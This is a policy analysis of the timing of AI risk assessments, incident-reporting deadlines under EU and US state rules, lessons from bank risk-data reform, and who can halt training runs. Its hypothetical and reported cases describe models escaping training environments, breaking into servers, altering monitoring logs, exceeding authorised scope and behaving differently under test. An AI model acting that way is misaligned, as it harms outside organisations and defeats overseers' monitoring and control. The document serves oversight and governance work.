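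Capability triggers track the risk most closely, but the developer has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full assessment. A quick preliminary test solves this as long as it can still detect improvement, which Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research no longer can. The developer also interprets the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer share the final judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as co-founder Sam McCandlish.

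Developers can also change how they define a threshold. Anthropic originally set its automated research threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It clarified this in April 2026 and changed it again in July, a week before the August report's coverage date. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The July change probably didn't affect the August finding, because Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The company also published its reasons and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. But a developer that can revise a threshold as its models approach it has a way to avoid crossing the threshold, whatever its motives.

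An earlier and less demanding threshold would make borderline disputes, such as whether an acceleration of 1.97 times is close enough to 2, less important. Anthropic's policy suggests that such a threshold may be sensible but doesn't set one. If the company had promised modest extra safeguards at 1.5 times, they would have been due by late September, when, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

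The invented developer should use all three triggers and reassess as soon as any one of them is met. It could set them at 91 days, a doubling of effective compute, and a clear rise on its quick intrusion screen. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute also doubles in about three months, so the developer would do about four assessments a year if each one reset both the time and compute counts. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would double every 47 days and the developer would do about eight. At two weeks each, the full intrusion tests would then take 16 weeks of the year, which is demanding but possible. The developer couldn't run laboratory trials that often, so for biological risks it would have to rely on a wide margin and precautionary safeguards.

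## What timing do laws and codes of practice require?

Since 2025 the EU and three US states have adopted rules with deadlines for reporting AI risks. A developer can't change these rules the way Anthropic changed its own triggers for a new assessment. Developers have between one and 15 days to report a serious incident. If a model is becoming more dangerous but has not yet caused an incident, the authorities may not hear about it for months.

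### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Code requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, including during development. They choose the trigger points, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or access to new tools, and must justify their choices in their safety frameworks. The Code sets no minimum number of tests.

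Developers must do a full assessment before placing a model on the EU market, and another if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If that is because of a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The Code suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks) for most evaluations. Some testers reportedly had less than a week for OpenAI's o3.

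The Code also addresses assessment results that go out of date. A developer must set a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, and must estimate in its framework when its models will reach the next risk tier. But the Code gives no formula for the margin, so a developer could formally comply with a margin that is too small.

A developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable model is less than a month from release. The first report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days, or three weeks, later. Anthropic's two releases in September 2026 were also three weeks apart, so the full report on one model could arrive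 as the next one launches.

A developer can skip outside evaluations and six-monthly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that would make it materially more dangerous.

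This is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model. It also limits how far small updates can add up, because the reference model must normally have completed a full assessment. However, models released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as reference models without one. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time to rely on a failed comparison.

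### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They matter most for models that stay inside the company, since SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

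Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It keeps the 24-hour rule for imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

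Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It has the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From January 1, 2028, it also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law left them out.

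| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Internal models and mid-training risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | The previous report | Six months | AI Office | Developers must test during training, but the first report is due only at release |
| EU Code, serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Both covered |
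| SB 53, internal-use summary | The previous summary | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Internal use covered; training not mentioned |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Both covered once the model passes the compute limit |
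| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | Learning or determining that it occurred (accounts differ) | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | Internal use covered; mid-training probably, as in California |
| SB 315, critical safety incident | Probably discovery, as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State emergency agency and Attorney General | Probably both, as in California |
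| SB 315, audit | The calendar | One year | An independent auditor does the work, and the law sets rules for reporting and publishing the results | Internal use covered through the developer's framework |

Few of these deadlines concern the board, but SB 53 requires large developers to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company could therefore follow this rule even if its directors learned of a concern three months after an employee raised it.

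### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28 for the Californian and EU rules, is looser than the Code in several places. Signatories to the Code "will" run lighter tests at their trigger points, while OpenAI only "may" run them. The only trigger points the framework names are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. It doesn't name a date, an amount of compute or a stage of training.

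The rules also differ on when a developer can skip a six-monthly update. The Code allows this if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, so OpenAI could skip the update if a model had become more deceptive but no more capable. OpenAI separately promises to update a report when its safety case weakens, which should cover a serious change of this kind if someone notices it.

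The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is a model getting around oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI detects, triages, investigates and repairs incidents, then reports them to the authorities "within the required deadlines". It sets no deadline in hours for any internal step. If OpenAI completed the steps one after another, a 72-hour limit could easily pass before its lawyers decided that an incident was reportable.

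These gaps may be smaller in practice because the document is a public summary of a fuller EU framework, and OpenAI has a separate incident response plan that may contain internal deadlines. OpenAI is also more cautious than the rules require in at least one respect, since it treats a single test of a model's capability as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

### An incident on day 9

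Suppose all of these rules are in force in the spring of 2028, when the invented developer begins post-training with 60 days left until the model is finished. On day 2, the model escapes its training environment, breaks into another company's server and alters the monitoring logs to hide what it did. An engineer discovers this on day 9.

| Report | Deadline, counted from discovery on day 9 | Deadline, if counted from the event on day 2 |
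|---|---|---|
| Any of the three states, if there is imminent danger | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| New York and Illinois | Day 12 | Day 5 |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| California | Day 24 | Day 17 |

The first row applies only if someone's life or health is at immediate risk, for example because the server controls hospital equipment.

The EU report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The root cause analysis can come later. If the developer files on day 14 and the incident remains unresolved, an update is due by day 42. If the developer resolves the incident on day 50, the final report is due by day 110, which is 50 days after post-training ends.

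The EU duty might not apply at all. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but it also adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, requires a result such as a death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that a break-in with no such result doesn't count. Relying on that argument would be unwise, since the Code names cyberattacks explicitly.

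Under California's SB 53, the altered logs matter more for reporting than the break-in. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Altering logs to hide a break-in could qualify. If the model had attacked the same server without deceiving anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it to California.

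Whether SB 53 requires a report can also depend on when in training the incident happens. During post-training, the earlier computation counts towards California's limit of 10^26 operations. But suppose the incident happened on day 9 of a 100-day pre-training run that will use 5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate. The run would have used only 0.45 × 10^26 operations by then and would not pass the limit until day 20. On a literal reading, the model would not yet be a frontier model, so SB 53 would encourage the developer to report the incident but not require it. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which this run would reach on day 2.

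If a developer's model attacks a company, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the developer to tell that company. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which sets out OpenAI's policy positions, supports such a duty for attacks during development or evaluation. This duty would be useful because the victim has the most urgent need to know.

Suppose instead that there was no break-in, but on day 9 the model's intrusion score rose from 48 to 57, past the developer's threshold of 50. No incident deadline applies. Under the Code, the developer may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable, but it doesn't have to report that judgement until the model's release. The result might reach California's authorities in the next internal-use summary, if staff are using the model and the developer has assessed the risk. If the last summary went out on day 1, the next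 could arrive around day 92, a month after post-training ends. The strict deadlines therefore mostly cover lagging indicators, and developers may not have to promptly tell the authorities when a leading indicator crosses its threshold.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty, so a voluntary promise in it to pause at a score of 50 becomes enforceable. The risk of a penalty also gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague, since a precise rule is easier to break. A developer can amend its framework, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

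### Event, discovery or determination?

A deadline that runs from the event limits the total delay, but a developer can't report an event it doesn't know about. In the invented case, three of the four event-based deadlines would have passed before the engineer found anything. Starting from discovery is fairer, but it gives a developer with poor monitoring more time. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of SB 53 as requiring reports within 15 days "of the incident", while the final law's deadline runs from discovery.

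Faster detection can speed up reporting about as much as a stricter deadline. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents were probably responsible. A deadline of 15 days after discovery would have allowed a report as late as 24 days after the attack began, and a 72-hour deadline would have allowed one as late as 12 days after. OpenAI's later replay suggested that it could have detected the agents' escape within 30 minutes, in which case the 72-hour deadline would have fallen about three days after the escape.

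A reporting deadline is weaker still if it runs only from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Accounts of New York's law differ on whether it works this way. CIO Dive reports a limit of 72 hours from "learning" that an incident occurred, while Greek News USA's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* gives 72 hours from "determining" it. If the engineer finds the altered logs on day 9 and the lawyers decide on day 15 that they amount to an incident, the report is due on day 12 under the first wording and day 18 under the second. The EU's deadline is harder to postpone, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

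It would be best to combine a reporting deadline that starts at discovery with a duty to monitor. Lehane supports compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the Code already requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers. Regulators should also ask for the date of discovery. California's form records the date of the incident, so officials can see how late a report is, but they can't tell from the required details whether the developer was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it.

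### Enforcement and revision

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws before January 1, 2027. New York has already amended its law once, and the changes delayed enforcement until then, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, so a single late report would cost far less than a delayed release. Illinois allows penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

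Outsiders will learn about incidents slowly. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later. California exempts individual reports from public records requests. This protects sensitive details and may make companies more willing to report, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies met the deadlines.

The rules can also go out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change definitions such as the compute limit, although the legislature would still have to make any change. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter suggested reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A capability that doubles every 122 days grows about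 63-fold in two years. This growth is less of a problem for the Code than for a law with fixed numbers, because developers set their own thresholds under the Code, but the AI Office then has to check whether each developer has kept its thresholds up to date.

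## What does banking's experience with timely risk data show?

Since 2013, international standards have specified how quickly and reliably large banks should produce risk figures. Most of these banks missed the deadline for meeting them by years, even though supervisors could penalise them for being late.

### What went wrong in 2008

A bank's exposure to a company is the amount it could lose if that company failed. Suppose a bank has lent a company $400 million, owns $150 million of its bonds, and would lose another $250 million on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The bank's exposure is $800 million. If three departments record these amounts in separate databases, and one lists the company under a subsidiary's name, each department sees a moderate sum and nobody sees the total.

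When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, other firms urgently needed such totals for every institution that might fail next. Many could not produce them within hours, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), a review by financial supervisors from several countries. One firm could add up its exposure to a single large institution within a day, but at times that autumn it needed figures for a dozen or more. Working through twelve one at a time could have taken twelve days. Markets moved much faster, and in the days around Lehman's bankruptcy, investors asked one fund that held Lehman's debt to return more than $40 billion, about 67% of its net assets.

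Years of mergers had left firms with incompatible systems, and staff compiled many figures by hand. Some trades were outside the main risk model but made up a disproportionately large share of the measured exposure. In several cases, firms admitted they had taken different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

The supervisors had asked twenty large firms to rate themselves against recommended practice. All twenty gave themselves full marks for governance policies and for roles and responsibilities, while two-thirds said they only partly met the standard for estimating exposures within hours. The supervisors thought the ratings were generous, partly because some firms had taken full credit for improvements they had only planned. A firm can reorganize its committees in weeks but may need years to replace its databases. AI developers' safety frameworks are likewise stronger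 on decision-making roles than on quantitative measures.

Better data helped firms respond to risks, although it would not have made bad mortgages sound. The Senior Supervisors Group found that firms with well-developed systems for tracking exposures could reduce their risks early and react quickly when exposures changed sharply.

### What the Basel Committee asked for

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, responded in January 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, which bankers call BCBS 239 after its document number. The first two of its 14 principles cover governance and computer systems, the next four cover a bank's ability to gather and combine risk data, and the next five cover the reports it makes from that data. The last three are for supervisors, who must review banks' compliance, make them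 fix problems, and cooperate across borders.

To keep risk data accurate, banks should combine it mostly automatically, apply controls as strong as those for accounting data, and check the results against their accounts. They should aim for one authoritative source for each type of risk. They also need a dictionary of terms, so that a term like "exposure" means the same thing in every department.

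To be complete, the data must cover every material risk, including commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. The bank must be able to break down the total by business line, legal entity, industry and region. It can leave something out only if the omission would not affect a decision, and it should be able to explain why.

The timeliness principle does not set a number of hours or days. The right speed depends on how quickly a risk can change and how much it matters to the bank. In a crisis, however, a bank must be able to produce figures rapidly for all its critical risks, which include:

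- total credit exposure to a large corporate borrower
- exposure to trading partners, including through derivatives
- trading positions, limits and concentrations in particular markets
- cash flows and funding
- urgent operational indicators, such as system failures and unauthorised access

Adaptability means being able to answer questions nobody planned for. A supervisor might name ten countries and a date, and the bank should be able to quickly add up its exposure to those countries on that date.

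A bank's board and senior managers decide how often they receive risk reports. They should consider how fast each risk can change, and ask for reports more often in a crisis, when they may need some figures within the day. The Basel Committee also wants banks to test routinely whether they can produce accurate reports on time, particularly under stress. Supervisors can test this themselves by asking for selected figures at short notice.

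These aims can conflict, since a figure that takes two hours to produce has usually had fewer checks than one that takes two weeks. The Committee expects banks to meet all the principles together but accepts trade-offs in exceptional cases, such as an urgent question about an unfamiliar risk. In those cases, decision-makers must know the figure's shortcomings.

### How many banks complied?

Banks on the 2011 and 2012 lists of globally important institutions had until January 2016 to comply with BCBS 239, the Basel Committee's principles on risk data. Some warned early that they would be late, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication that cited the Committee's surveys. Later compliance counts come from Investment Executive, Deloitte's *BCBS 239 progress report* (2024) and the Committee's own reports.

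| Survey or assessment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2013 survey | 10 banks expected to miss the deadline |
| Next survey, before the deadline | 14 of 31 banks expected to miss it |
| 2017 report | 1 bank fully complied, and 24 did not expect to until the end of 2018 |
| 2019 assessment | No bank fully complied |
| 2022 assessment, published in November 2023 | 2 of 31 banks fully complied |

In *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), published seven years after the deadline, the Basel Committee found no principle that all 31 banks had fully implemented. A bank can lose full compliance, for example by buying a company with incompatible systems. According to Finadium's *BCBS warns on gaps in data aggregation and reporting practices*, every bank had more work to do, either to comply fully or to stay compliant.

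Timeliness was one of the areas in which banks' average rating fell between 2019 and 2022, according to the consultancy Forvis Mazars (2024). The average doesn't show whether the banks had become slower or their supervisors had become stricter.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found much the same. In 2016 it began reviewing 25 banks, and none fully followed the principles. Many monthly risk reports took 40 or more working days to produce, according to the ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024). At that pace, directors would get end-of-January figures in late March.

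Unlike the Basel principles, the guide gives a specific limit. The ECB generally considers a monthly or quarterly report that takes more than 20 working days to produce too slow for the bank to react in time, even in normal conditions. Twenty working days is about 28 calendar days, so the directors of a bank that reports quarterly and takes the full 20 days may rely on figures up to 119 days old. That is almost the same as the invented AI developer's 121 days. AI time horizons have recently doubled in four months, which a bank's loans rarely do, so a developer that copied the banking limit would be using a rule meant for slower risks. The ECB says that faster-changing risks need more frequent reports.

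Banks still had not caught up by the end of 2025. The ECB (2025) assessed 105 banks that year and, in its results, renewed its focus on fixing "long-standing deficiencies" in their risk reporting. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) reports that a separate review of lending to small and medium-sized businesses found banks using outdated data in their assessments. The consultancy Grant Thornton's *Resilience Redefined* notes that these priorities again include better risk reporting.

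### Why did it take so long?

Much of the explanation is that a bank pays for new data systems immediately, while the benefit is a loss it avoids years later. In 2013 the Basel Committee warned that banks might give the work less priority as memories of the crisis faded. The ECB adds that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses from bad data, so managers see the full cost of the project but little of what it saves.

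Boards also paid too little attention. The Basel Committee found that banks' programmes were often underfunded and too narrow, and that several banks had underestimated how much their projects depended on one another. For instance, a bank that changes how it numbers its customers may have to change every system that uses the old numbers. A department that fixes only its own database can make the group's total less reliable for a while.

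The January 2016 deadline was also weak because the principles set no automatic penalty for missing it. Supervisors could demand repairs, limit a bank's growth or make it hold more capital, but they had to decide to do so. The ECB has since threatened to go further and, in severe cases, remove the board members responsible.

The count of fully compliant banks makes the record look somewhat worse than it was, because a bank fails if it falls short on a single principle. If a bank had an 80% chance of fully meeting each of the 11 principles that apply to banks, and the chances were independent, it would meet all 11 only 9% of the time. Among 31 banks, we would expect about three to pass, close to the two that did. A count of two is therefore compatible with a lot of partial progress. The calculation doesn't show that banks met 80% of the principles, because the chances are not really independent.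 Poor computer systems, for example, can cause several failures at once. The ECB found late reports and large-scale miscalculations, which are stronger evidence of a serious problem than the count.

### What would the principles mean for an AI developer?

The Committee wrote its principles for banks, so the right-hand column below is an analogy, not a Basel standard.

| Principle | At a bank | At an AI developer |
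|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Risk figures agree with the accounts | Reported scores agree with the stored test results |
| Completeness | All material exposures, on or off the balance sheet | All models and checkpoints in training, testing or use, including internal ones |
| Timeliness | Critical exposures available rapidly in a crisis | Access, safeguards, alerts and latest test results available within hours |
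| Adaptability | Exposure to any group of countries on a given date | Every model that shares a particular flaw, dataset or tool |
| Frequency | More reports when a risk changes faster | More reports during a large training run or after an incident |

The developer would start with a single register of its models and checkpoints, including any old versions and specialised variants that someone can still run. Each entry would give the checkpoint's parent, the training since then, the people and systems using it, the tools it can call, the monitors that cover it, and the date and result of each test. A register could have made it easy to see that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were off during the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, although someone would still have had to recognise that gap as dangerous.

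Shared definitions matter because two teams can test the same model and report very different scores. Suppose a model solves each hacking task in a test on 20% of its attempts. A team that gives it one attempt per task reports 20%, while a team that gives it five independent attempts and counts any success reports 67%. If the first figure appears in the spring board report and the second in the summer one, directors will think the model has become much more dangerous. If the order is reversed, the model could look safer even though it has become more dangerous.

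Bankers use the term data lineage for a record of where each figure came from and how it changed. For the invented developer's intrusion score, this record would trace the figure in the board report back to the checkpoint, the tools, the version of the grading software, and the model's attempts. When the developer's evaluators found a scoring bug that had inflated the result from 51 to 54, they could have used the stored attempts to regrade earlier checkpoints the same day. Without those attempts, they would have had to rerun a test of up to 40 hours on each checkpoint that still existed.

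### A crisis drill

The ECB's review of 25 banks included a "fire drill" for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs out of cash. An AI developer's internal auditors could run a similar drill without warning. At 9 a.m., they would tell the company that someone had stolen a checkpoint from day 13 of post-training. By 5 p.m., the executives and the board's risk committee would need a full account of what the stolen model can do, how old the evidence for that is, which other models share its weaknesses, where each of those is running, and which safeguards still work. Safeguards on the company's own servers wouldn't protect against misuse of the stolen copy, because the thief could run it elsewhere.

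Suppose the developer has 12 models in use and 20 indicators for each, or 240 figures in total. If staff need 15 minutes to find and check each figure by hand, the work takes 60 hours. Five people sharing it would need 12 hours and miss the deadline. A good register could produce the same figures in minutes, leaving staff most of the day to interpret them.

The auditors should then count the models that staff forgot, the figures they could not trace and the results with the wrong date. They should accept "not tested" as an answer, because penalizing it would encourage people to guess. They should also change the scenario each time. Otherwise the company may learn to produce one report well but remain unable to answer other questions.

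### Where the comparison breaks down

If a bank's records are complete, a computer can add up its exposure to a company from them, but somebody has to test a new checkpoint before its developer can record how well it hacks.

In the drill, the developer might have tested the checkpoints from day 10 and day 15 and found scores of 48 and 57. It could estimate that the stolen checkpoint, from day 13, would score between those, but a model's abilities can jump or fall back during training, so the true score might lie outside that range. With a perfect register, the executives would learn immediately that nobody had tested the day 13 checkpoint, but getting a proper score would still take days or weeks.

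Suppose that, of the developer's 30 days of processing, testing takes 14 and collecting, checking and presenting the results takes the other 16. If faster data systems cut those 16 days to one, the total would fall to 15.

| Reporting schedule | Greatest age of a figure now | With faster data systems |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 121 days | 106 days |
| Daily | 31 days | 16 days |

Halving the delay for daily reports is well worth doing, but it does not shorten testing. The gain is even smaller for biological risks, because no database would have shortened the 58 days of laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

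Banks' risk figures are not all simple sums either. In 2008, some firms were unsure whether their own departments were valuing the same investment at the same price. Banks also use stress tests, which estimate how much they would lose in an imagined crisis. The Basel Committee treats the results as approximations and asks banks to set standards for how accurate and timely they must be. A capability evaluation is more like a stress test than a total of loans, so developers could sensibly adopt the same rule by stating how far each estimate might be wrong.

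The Senior Supervisors Group reported that even after the crisis, banks' most common stress tests replayed extreme events from the past, because managers found these more credible than invented ones. Such tests can miss new kinds of events, just as safety tests that evaluators build from a model's known failures can miss new kinds of failures.

Two other differences make the developer's task harder than the bank's. A bank can add up its loans to one borrower, but a developer can't add up several models' scores on an intrusion test to measure their combined risk. The greatest danger may come from the strongest model alone or from several weaker ones working together, and a developer can't tell which from a register of individual scores. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas auditing a loan doesn't change its size.

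Developers have an advantage over the banks because most are young companies without decades of merged computer systems, and their software already records much of what their models do. They could plausibly build a good register in months, though newer software would not make a board pay attention to the register. But they have less time than the banks, which got three years from publication to deadline. A capability that doubles every 122 days grows about 500-fold in three years. It therefore makes sense for a developer to run its first drill before the register is finished, and to start by fixing whatever staff could not find during the drill.

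## Who can stop a release or a training run between board meetings?

If a developer learns on a Friday evening that a training run has become dangerous, somebody needs permission to stop it that night. A board can grant this permission in advance by giving a named person or committee standing authority to delay or halt work without waiting for the board.

Executives can already stop almost any release or training run, because they run the company. Developers' published rules are much less clear about who has to act on a warning and how quickly, and about who can refuse a restart.

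### Who decides at four developers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on development and release plans and on the risk assessments behind them. They then promptly send the decision, the assessment and staff feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need prior approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' AI.

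The officer also receives reports from staff that the company has broken the policy. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports, but must hear promptly about any that Anthropic confirms and that involve a material safety risk. The policy names no deputy for the officer and does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

In its firmest promise to stop, Anthropic says it will delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

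Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI also asked the group to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these roles may change (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

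OpenAI's safety committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power comes from agreements OpenAI reached when it restructured in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. The committee's chair does not sit on the board of the for-profit company. The agreements specifically mention halting releases, so the committee's power over a training run is less certain.

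The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sends the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold to internal bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, but does not specify which body decides or how soon. Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision on releasing a high-risk model to the executives responsible for AI governance "or their delegates", so a decision need not wait for an absent executive. Microsoft also promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, but does not say who would order the pause.

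### How work stopped in 2026

OpenAI halted work several times in 2026, in addition to pausing its use of the long-running internal model. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. When OpenAI moved work into more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research. This was sensible because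 a pause that also stops safety research can take longer to end.

The halt on September 20 went less smoothly. Staff acknowledged the alert about the escaped model within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) says it was unclear whether staff were supposed to stop the run themselves.

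OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule for critical alerts 33 days earlier. Under the rule, the safety, security and research teams were "expected to pause the activity" when the 30 minutes ran out. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported a stronger version, in which the run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. The difference mattered in September, when the run lasted five times as long as the rule allowed. Because the rule is addressed to three teams, each can also assume that another will act.

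OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. To test its repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not announce this until October 23. It did not resume the run involved in the escape and planned a new one with further alignment work.

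In the same period, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures followed the company's disclosure in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

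| Halt in 2026 | Signal | Speed | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | "Immediately", though OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after nine days | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Job by job, under new controls |
| OpenAI, August | The same attack, and evidence about Astra | Start date not given | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the largest planned run | After two weeks, and on August 28 for the largest run |
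| OpenAI, September 20 | Monitoring alert | 2.5 hours after staff acknowledged it | One training run | Never |
| OpenAI, September | The same escape | Within five days | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | October 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not given; the press reported it on September 28 | The October release | Not given |
| Anthropic, summer | Breaches of three organisations, the earliest in April | Start date not given | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | After several weeks |

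The August 28 date comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much more about what was halted than about who made the decisions. Neither company appears to have named the people who ordered these halts or approved the restarts, but their rules suggest that OpenAI's leadership and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the larger decisions. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did not order any of the halts.

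The missing names matter most for restarts, because the executives who want a model finished may also judge whether the repairs are good enough. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, so they were not yet a firm condition for a restart.

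### What a 35-second switch can do

OpenAI's 35-second stop control is a better way to carry out a stop order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system of the same name that tracks research jobs.

Every job must request an ID from Control Room when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitoring system or a researcher tells Control Room to cancel the ID, and the engine then refuses all further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't overload Control Room with checks. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

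Raj says OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. A stop therefore doesn't depend on a job's own code. If Control Room, the safety system, fails, the engines reject every request, so research halts instead of continuing unsupervised.

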